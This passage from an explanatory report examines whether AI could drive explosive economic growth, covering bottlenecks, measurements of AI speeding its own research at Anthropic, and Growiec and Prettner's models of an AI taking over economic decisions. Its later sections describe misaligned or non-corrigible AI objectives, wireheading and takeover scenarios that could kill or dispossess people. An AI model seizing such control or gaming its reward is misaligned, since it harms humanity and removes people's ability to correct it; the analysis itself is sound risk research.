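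Neither estimate is reliable. Together they rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses raw compute, but if that were the right measure, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the result.

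Whether scarce compute holds back AI research depends largely on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed gain like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, but an AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments might. Buying more compute helps only if the company's models grow more slowly than its compute.

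Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI thinking can replace human thinking in research but leaves compute for experiments to future studies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds other possible bottlenecks, including compute for training new models and for running existing ones.

### Land, energy and building time

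Production also needs things that nobody can manufacture, such as land. Suppose land earns 5% of income and its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 1. Doubling all machines and AI workers then raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Consider an AK economy that saves 25% of output and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year, with *a*, output per unit of capital, starting at one. Capital grows by 20% a year at first and by 13% a year once it has increased a thousandfold. Growth would stop only after capital had increased about a hundred trillionfold.

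Better technology can more than make up for the loss. Let *d* be the share of income earned by inputs that investment can expand, and *r* the returns to research for the economy's technology as a whole. When output doubles, investment and research spending double too. The extra inputs eventually raise output by *d* of a doubling and the better technology by *r* of a doubling, so growth accelerates if

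d + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take *r* = 0.32 from a study of the American economy, so *d* has to exceed 0.68. By this estimate, fixed factors that earn less than 32% of income don't prevent explosive growth.

Land's share stays at 5% only if its elasticity of substitution with all other inputs is 1. If the elasticity is ½, the share rises as other inputs accumulate and passes 32%, the point where acceleration would end, once they have grown about ninefold. With an elasticity of 0.9, the other inputs could grow by a factor of hundreds of millions before reaching that point. Technology that gets more out of each hectare postpones the limit because it has the same effect as adding land.

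Much of the world's land and energy is also unused. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, buildings and towns cover about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the planet carries 1,000 or 10,000 times as much energy as people use (they give both figures). The usable amount is smaller, since crops and forests need sunlight too. If output needed built-up land in the same proportion as today, it could grow nearly seventyfold, which takes 16 years at 30% annual growth. Land would therefore end an explosion within decades but wouldn't prevent one from starting.

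Slow construction could prevent explosive growth. China sustained growth of around 10% a year while it caught up with richer countries, and reached about 15% at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that rate. But China could copy factories from other countries, while an automated economy would have to design many of its own. Binder's estimate suggests that construction time alone would still allow growth above 30% a year.

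The bottleneck might also be something nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu note that economic growth has become about thirty times as fast since the agricultural era, and that one new bottleneck, a slowdown in population growth, appeared in that time. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates another tenfold. They settle on a lower probability after looking at land, energy and capital. Both numbers are little more than guesses, because there is only one past case.

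### Regulation, adoption and demand

Besides reserving some jobs for people, a government could restrict large training runs or the data companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades, given the economic and military rewards for relaxing them.

Restrictions on training would also become harder to enforce. In computer vision, the compute needed for a given result has halved every 9 to 16 months. If that continued for ten years, the same result would need 180 to 10,000 times less compute, and a rule aimed at giant data centres would miss more and more developers. Erdil and Besiroglu add that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret between the 1780s and the 1840s, despite banning its export and the emigration of skilled workers. But British factories could use the machines freely, so the episode is weak evidence about how well a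 government could restrict AI at home.

Adoption may be slow even without new laws. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold, growth would average 12% a year if the change took 80 years, and 30% if it took 35. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. They are less confident about what would happen if firms couldn't trust AI to do what they intend and so kept people in charge of it. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people for this reason and σ were a third, output would rise only about eightfold, which could well rule out explosive growth.

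Customers may prefer people for some services, just as they watch human chess players even though computers play better. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.7 and people insisted on human work for a tenth of all tasks, output could still rise about 3,000-fold. Even if such preferences held back GDP, chip or weapon production could grow explosively.

AI might also make people better off without raising GDP. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a blog post, notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that American growth would soon exceed 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024, it did so only in 2004 and 2021. Kurzweil's explanation is that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. FAI adds that better entertainment could lower output if people worked less to enjoy it. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free content would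 have added only 0.03 percentage points to annual American growth between 1995 and 2014, which is far too little to hide an explosion.

The best-known low forecast for AI is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expected AI to raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over the following decade. That same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher on the first estimate and about 7% higher on the second. Both estimates cover AI's near-term effects, not an economy with AGI. Forecasts still differed in 2026. Bayesian Investor predicted growth of 30% by 2040 in July, while Conversable Economist still expected modest effects for a decade or two in August.

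Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth. They give five of them a 10–33% chance each of preventing it: regulation, fixed factors, slow automation, AI that doesn't do what people intend, and errors in official statistics. They give the other four, including physical limits and a preference for human work, a 1–10% chance each. If the objections were independent, with chances of 20% for each of the first five and 5% for each of the rest, there would be a 27% chance that none of them prevented explosive growth.

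Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds higher, at about even if AGI arrives this century, partly because they don't think the objections are independent. Most of the objections matter only if σ is low. If large numbers of highly capable AI systems turn out to be good at solving problems in general, they may also find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

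## What current measurements say about the feedback loop

Whether AI can find ways around these bottlenecks depends partly on how much it already speeds up its own improvement. In September 2026, nine researchers, most of them economists, tried to calculate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough for this, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

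### Loops drawn as arrows

Cunningham and colleagues draw the research process as a graph. An arrow from compute to AI capability, for example, means compute helps produce capability. The arrow's strength is the percentage by which capability rises when compute rises by 1%. Economists call this an elasticity too, but it differs from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another.

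The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability makes algorithms improve 0.4% faster. The loop from algorithms to capability and back then has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A single weak arrow therefore weakens the whole loop. If more capable AI didn't help researchers at all, the loop's strength would be zero, even if better algorithms made AI much more capable.

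When several loops return to the same quantity, their strengths add up. The current level of algorithms also affects the pace of research directly, with a strength of 1 − β in the idea production function. If β is 0.5, this direct effect is 0.5 and the total is 1.3. The total is the exponent q in the equation for self-reinforcing growth, so progress accelerates if it exceeds 1.

The strength of the feedback loop can change as AI improves, which may produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can at most double its speed.

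### Narrow and broad skill

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop requires only narrow capabilities, so these could accelerate while broad ones did not. For both to accelerate, better algorithms must keep improving broad capabilities, and this effect must not weaken too quickly as the algorithms advance.

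Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to come sooner, because AI learns fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. They mention that it could spread if an AI trained to do well on benchmarks discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

This distinction matters for models in which AI also runs the economy, because nobody can quickly check the result of a decision such as approving a factory. A measured acceleration in AI research is therefore weak evidence that AI is getting better at such decisions.

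People also disagree about how much of AI research consists of tasks that a computer can check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion, thinks AI research closely resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one. But that estimate is about speed, and Cunningham and colleagues doubt whether fast, persistent work on checkable problems would produce the ideas behind broader abilities.

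### Where "not strong enough" comes from

To apply their condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three measurable parts:

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. As in other feedback loops, the choice of scale doesn't affect the result.

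The calculation uses a value of 1 for the returns to research, λ/β, because algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, meaning a given result needs about a third of the compute, while the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. The value for the last term comes from the finding that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). This assumes that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute.

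The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point.

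At 9%, the loop has a strength of 0.56, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms eventually leads to a little over half of another doubling. The loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects this result.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.56 |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times | 1.18 |
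| The whole fourfold gain came with the last eight ECI points | 1.13 |
| Researchers' labour is a third of research effort, and AI raises only that third | 0.19 |

All of these alternatives are plausible. The tenfold figure, a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers every stage of training, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues think that each ECI point now adds more to research than it used to, so an average over 16 points probably understates the latest gains. On the other hand, they cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and AI that speeds up researchers does not by itself supply more compute. The conclusion that the loop is too weak is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the data can't rule out a loop that already exceeds 1.

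The assumption that better algorithms work like more compute may also be wrong. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study the paper discusses, found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, automated research would achieve less with fixed compute. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and AI with fixed compute might look for different ones.

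A METR experiment suggests that AI agents doing research on their own still run out of ideas quickly. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. People needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress had almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of research.

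### How much faster AI makes researchers

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) argued that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Experiments give much smaller numbers. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the study, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, again with an interval that includes zero. These figures may understate the true gain, which could be much larger for the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

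In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's code output may similarly have grown more than its value. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but a July note from METR (2026) lists several reasons to discount this figure. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may use it for code that would not have been worth writing by hand.

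Even a correct figure for the gain in researchers' productivity would overstate how much research speeds up, because research also needs compute. The July note includes a guess that research would go twice as fast if each researcher became about 3.5 times as productive. By that rule, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up research about 2.1 times, and the strength of the loop would be 0.31.

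### Two more sceptical estimates

In a September 2026 guest post for Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives the same range if AI raised total research effort by only about 30% to 60% over those 16 ECI points. So most of the difference between Naam's figure and theirs could come from how much of the gain researchers report becomes faster research.

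Naam also points out that AI does much better on benchmarks than in real research. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Models at OpenAI, working without help, reached the same success rate only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are different, but the twelvefold gap is a good reason not to infer research ability from benchmark scores.

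According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude from an economic model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) showed that research productivity had fallen sharply across many industries, products and firms. For example, doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

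Harder ideas mean that β is above zero, but the software loop slows down only if β exceeds λ. Harder ideas alone therefore don't prevent an explosion. In chips, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about every two years, or about twenty times in all. Garicano and Imas's result therefore rules out the most extreme version of the loop, in which each idea makes the next one easier to find, but not acceleration in general.

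### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews there. METR estimates that, on tasks with clear instructions, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

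METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

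Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

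The measurement has other weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

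METR saw no sign of a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This offers only limited support for a lasting acceleration, because METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its conclusion.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Quantity | Data | Value | Conclusion |
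|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Research effort gained per ECI point | Public benchmarks, growth estimates and a survey of Anthropic staff | About 9%, against a threshold of 15% | Not yet self-sustaining, but getting stronger |
| Naam | Increase in strength the loop needs | Published data and his own model | 5 to 10 times | No runaway loop soon without a breakthrough |
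| Garicano and Imas, as summarised by Noahpinion | Difficulty of finding AI ideas | AI progress compared with research spending | Probably rising | An explosion is less likely |
| METR | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before | Anthropic's index, unreleased models, internal data and interviews | 1.9 times, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI | AI is already speeding up progress substantially |

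Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. In his September post, Naam saw no acceleration yet in the overall rate of AI progress. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos, but that the internal models make this view hard to maintain. Anthropic's estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR's rose to 1.9 with the newer models.

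The result also depends on the choice of index. The figure drops to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

Research input also has no standard definition. METR compares progress with the calendar, while Garicano and Imas compare it with spending. If a company triples its research budget and makes progress twice as fast, it has accelerated, but each unit of progress costs 50% more, so both results can be right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a formula that combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers, weighted by the company's spending on each, which nobody outside the companies knows.

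The estimates also answer different questions, so METR's twofold acceleration doesn't contradict the finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. A loop with a strength *s* below 1 still amplifies the progress that growing numbers of researchers and chips would produce anyway. In the long run it makes that progress faster by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

This factor is 2.3 with the paper's 0.56, but only about 1.1 to 1.25 with Naam's 0.1 to 0.2. If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the loop's strength there is about 0.4, nearer to the paper's figure than to Naam's. If the 1.4 measured with all developers' models is the better figure and AI again caused 80% of the acceleration, the strength is about 0.24, close to Naam's range.

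This comparison works only if the faster pace is a lasting effect of the loop. A new tool that doubled researchers' productivity once would also speed up progress, but the effect would then fade as ideas got harder to find. One year of data isn't enough to tell a lasting effect from a temporary one. Measuring the pace after AI tools improve again could provide further evidence.

### What the companies report about themselves

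AI companies have begun to publish self-reported figures on how much of their research AI does. According to a graph from Anthropic that Naam reproduces, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

OpenAI's figures also show that AI is widely used but needs help. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. At that rate, a chain of ten such tasks would succeed only about one time in five, if failures were independent and nobody corrected them. METR reports that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

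Whether Anthropic had reached a twofold acceleration was already in doubt before METR's report. Anthropic's published risk report from August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

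The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On this evidence, Anthropic's progress has probably been about twice as fast for a year, though the index used may overstate it. No comparable outside investigation covers OpenAI or Google.

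Staff estimates are far higher than either company's measurements. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said in October that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. But if the polls were even roughly right about the increase, AI's contribution to research would be rising quickly.

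### Parameters without measurements

The most important unknown in the research loop is how much more research a more capable AI makes possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has almost no direct evidence on this, so it calculates a threshold and compares it with survey answers. The paper also found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, and little on the training compute of models since 2024. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for the compute used in experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

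The calibration also leaves out the economic loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loop would have to add another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Checking whether it does requires estimates of five more elasticities, including the response of output to AI capability. The little evidence available suggests that this response has been small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

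The feedback loop may be much stronger within an AI company than in the economy as a whole, because better models bring in revenue and investment at once. Frontier companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But they pay for most of their research with money raised on investors' expectations, not with sales, so revenue alone doesn't show how much extra compute a better model will let them buy. Davidson and colleagues have to assume values for much the same links in their calibration.

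There are no measurements for AI that makes economic decisions. Growiec and Prettner assume growth rates with and without a takeover, and nobody has estimated the elasticity of substitution between human high-level decisions and everything else an economy does. Nobody has measured what share of those decisions AI already makes, how much output would rise if it made more of them, or what share of output an AI planner would invest. Cunningham and colleagues' list of data that companies could publish includes none of these quantities, because in their graphs AI affects output through its capability and never by choosing what the economy produces.

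The nearest substitute is a test of research decisions. Anthropic compared its human researchers' choices with Claude's and reported that Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025. This self-reported figure measures how often the AI chose better, not how much the better choices were worth. Business decisions are also harder to compare, because a laboratory can often run both experiments it is choosing between, while a firm that builds a factory rarely finds out what it would have earned by building something else.

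## What the AI decision-maker maximises, and the risk to people

Whether a factory was worth building also depends on whose purpose it serves. It may suit an AI perfectly and be of no use to people. In a growth model, the purpose of economic decisions appears in the planner's objective function, a formula that gives every possible future a score. The planner picks the future with the highest score that the economy can reach. In the standard version, the planner chooses how much people consume at each date, C, so as to

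maximise ∫ e^(−pt) u(C) dt from today onwards, subject to dK/dt = Y − C − δK

The function u converts consumption into utility, economists' measure of how well off people are. The factor e^(−pt) gives less weight to utility further in the future. If impatience, p, is 3% a year, a benefit 23 years from now counts half as much as the same benefit today. In the equation for dK/dt, output that is consumed cannot also be invested.

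In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, the benevolent AI solves exactly this problem. They then consider what happens if the AI solves a slightly different one.

### Growth without people

Suppose the AI values paperclips, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Growiec and Prettner model this by replacing C with paperclips. The equations are otherwise unchanged, so the solution is the same. In the earlier AK example, the AI invests 55% of output and the economy grows by 13% a year, as it would under a planner who cared about people, but the other 45% of output becomes paperclips instead of goods for people to consume.

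Investment, steel production and the growth rate would look the same in both economies, so growth alone doesn't show that people gain. Growth is more closely tied to people's gains today because firms mostly earn money by making things that people want, or by supplying other firms that do.

An AI that maximised growth itself would also be dangerous because, like the firms that competition favours in Pueyo's scenario, it would reinvest everything and leave people nothing to consume. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that building AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would mean training it to pursue exponential growth, which could harm humanity. But companies train AI on particular tasks, not on a country's GDP, so such an economy wouldn't automatically produce an AI that pursues growth. The paper suggests replacing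 optimisation with "satisficing", which means aiming for enough instead of as much as possible. An AI with the goal of making only a million paperclips would have less reason to take over the whole economy, but it would also have no reason to run the rest of the economy for people.

### Five ways to fail people

Growiec and Prettner call an AI aligned if its goals fit people's long-run flourishing. They call it corrigible if it can correct those goals when it learns something new, and if the goals survive its own upgrades. An AI that lacks either property could fail people in five ways.

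In the simplest case, the AI is indifferent to people, like the paperclip maximiser. It gives them nothing, because it could use the same resources for its own goal. Growiec and Prettner assume that people then die at once. That follows only if the AI controls all resources from the first day and has no use for human work. While robots were scarce, an indifferent AI might keep feeding people for their labour, but only until machines needed fewer resources than people to do the same work.

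An AI may also value some of the things people need and not others. Growiec and Prettner, who take this idea from a 2021 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, split consumption into C₁ + C₂ and let the AI value only C₁. If C₂ is fresh water or a survivable temperature, and providing it uses resources, the AI provides none. The harm may come late. For example, an AI that maximises food has to keep the climate mild while crops grow outdoors, but it no longer has that reason once it can grow everything in sealed buildings. A simple sum implies that people could live on C₁ alone, so the conclusion that they would be harmed depends on the added assumption that they can't.

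The opposite mistake is to give the AI an objective that includes too much. The AI might count as consumption a new drug that makes people blissful and then kills them, or value bacteria that turn plants into energy but are deadly to humans. People survive until the AI starts producing the harmful good.

Even an AI with a good objective could overlook the side effects of growth, such as pollution, dangerous biotechnology or the loss of any meaningful role for people. To represent this, Growiec and Prettner let the yearly risk of extinction rise with the logarithm of consumption:

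yearly risk = ε ln C

If C starts at 1 and grows at rate g, then ln C = gt, and the risk goes up by εg every year. Humanity's expected survival after the takeover is

√(π/(2εg))

Suppose ε is 0.001 and growth is 30%. The yearly risk then rises by 0.03 percentage points each year, and people survive for about 72 years on average, by which time consumption has grown more than two-billion-fold. At 5% growth they survive for about 177 years. The formula assumes that people start at the lowest consumption worth living on. If they start at the much higher level that Growiec and Prettner use in their welfare calculations, the risk begins at about 1.1% a year and average survival at 30% growth falls to 47 years. Nobody has measured ε, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

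Finally, the AI might stop working. It might alter itself to receive its reward without earning it, which AI researchers call wireheading. It might also expect a future so bad that switching itself off scores higher. People who depended on it would then face the collapse in technology that Growiec and Prettner fear. An AI that stopped on its first day would do little harm, because people could still run the economy. The danger grows as people become more dependent on the AI, though even heavy dependence wouldn't make extinction certain.

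Growiec and Prettner combine these cases into one probability. AI causes a catastrophe if AGI arrives, takes over, and is either misaligned from the start or aligned but not corrigible. If arrival, takeover, misalignment and non-corrigibility each have a probability of 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 19% and the chance of a good takeover is 6%. If AGI is certain, takeover has a probability of 80%, and misalignment and non-corrigibility have 10% each, the chance of catastrophe is 15% but the chance of a good takeover is 65%. So two people who give similar chances of catastrophe may disagree completely about whether AGI is worth building. Growiec and Prettner made up these inputs to match public statements by well-known researchers and executives, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from zero to almost 100%.

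### How many people, and which ones

An AI could avoid all five failures and still adopt a policy that many people would reject, because welfare can mean several things. Growiec and Prettner give a general score for a population of N people with consumption c₁ to c_N:

N^ν × u((c₁^μ + … + c_N^μ)^(1/μ))

The exponent ν sets how much the number of people counts, and μ sets how much inequality matters. With ν at 1 the AI maximises total welfare, and with ν at 0 it ignores population size. As μ falls towards minus infinity, the score depends only on the person with the least.

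An example shows how much these objectives differ. Suppose the AI has 100 units of consumption to share out and can choose how many people exist. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, and at one unit, life is no better than death.

| People | Consumption each | Total utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 37 | 2.7 | 37 | 1.0 |
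| 90 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 0.1 |

An AI that maximises total utility chooses 37 people. If output doubles, it chooses twice as many people and still leaves each with 2.7 units, so growth never raises anyone's living standard. Growiec and Prettner connect this objective with Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, in which a vast population has lives barely worth living. Here the AI stops somewhat short of that, at nearly three times the break-even level, because each extra person reduces everyone else's share.

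An AI that maximises average utility prefers a population of two to a population of ten. Growiec and Prettner warn that it might reduce the population by means ranging from birth control to killing. None of their formulas includes a right to life. A rule that forbade the AI to harm anyone already alive would exclude the worst of these policies, but the AI would then score lower on its objective.

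An AI that maximises only the welfare of the worst-off person redistributes even when doing so is wasteful. Suppose two people can have either 90 and 10 units or, after heavy losses in the transfer, 20 each. Average utility is higher with 90 and 10 (3.4 compared with 3.0), but this AI would choose 20 each because the poorer person gets more. In Growiec and Prettner's equations, the AI that maximises average welfare ignores distribution because they apply u to everyone's combined consumption. If they applied it to each person separately, that AI would also share equally whenever transfers caused no losses.

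Voters can replace a government whose idea of welfare they dislike, but they couldn't replace an AI that had taken over. A disagreement about ν or μ would then become permanent unless the AI was willing to revise them.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

Growiec and Prettner next ask how high a risk of extinction a planner who cared only about people should accept in return for an AI takeover. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and there is no risk of extinction. After a takeover, the AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability q, or serves people perfectly and raises growth to between 5% and 40% a year. They assign death a utility of zero.

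The answer depends above all on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and also how strongly the planner dislikes risk. At η = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. The largest acceptable risk is then

q = (growth with takeover − growth without) / (growth with takeover + p ln C₀)

where C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the break-even level. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that ln C₀ is about 10.8. If growth after the takeover is 30% and impatience is 3%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. With η at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives it as 0.0028%, a slip for the probability 0.0028 in its table.)

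With log utility, the limit also depends heavily on the size of the boom, rising from 9% if growth reaches 5% to 53% if it reaches 40%. With η at 1.5, the limit stays between 0.11% and 0.30%, so the dispute over how fast an automated economy could grow hardly affects the decision.

When Growiec and Prettner reduce impatience from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk rises from 45% to 88% with log utility but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% with η at 1.5. A more patient planner gives more weight to the distant future. With log utility, the advantage of the boom keeps growing over time. With η at 1.5, slow growth eventually brings people almost as much utility as fast growth does, so a patient planner would be risking a very long future for little gain.

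The planner with log utility accepts certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth if extinction comes at least 42 years after the takeover. With η at 1.5, the planner requires at least 196 years. If the yearly risk instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, as in the example of side effects, the planner with η at 1.5 rejects the takeover altogether.

### A ceiling on utility

The gap between 45% and 0.28% arises because utility has a ceiling whenever η is above 1. Growiec and Prettner use the formula

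u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

At η = 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, however much people consume. In Growiec and Prettner's calibration, today's consumption already gives a utility of 1.99. Infinite consumption would raise this by only half a per cent, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. Even if the takeover brought infinite consumption on its first day, the planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.36%. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough boom can outweigh almost any risk.

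Charles Jones had already studied this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Running it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk). Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six years' consumption to an average American today, and this value rises as people get richer.

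With log utility, the value of a year of life rises slowly, reaching ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. People should therefore run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, it reaches ten once consumption is 57% higher, so people should run the AI for only four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't run the AI at all, even with log utility. Jones describes both risk figures as made up.

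### What a year of life is worth

Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth about six years' consumption can also be used to check Growiec and Prettner's numbers. It is based on the amounts people accept in return for small risks of death. These amounts imply that a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 more years, compared with annual consumption of about $40,000. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the value of a year of life follows from their choice of C₀, which puts today's consumption at roughly 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that level would be about 85 cents a year.

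The table compares the risks that Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts with the risks the same calculation gives if a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Impatience is 3% and growth after the takeover is 30% throughout.

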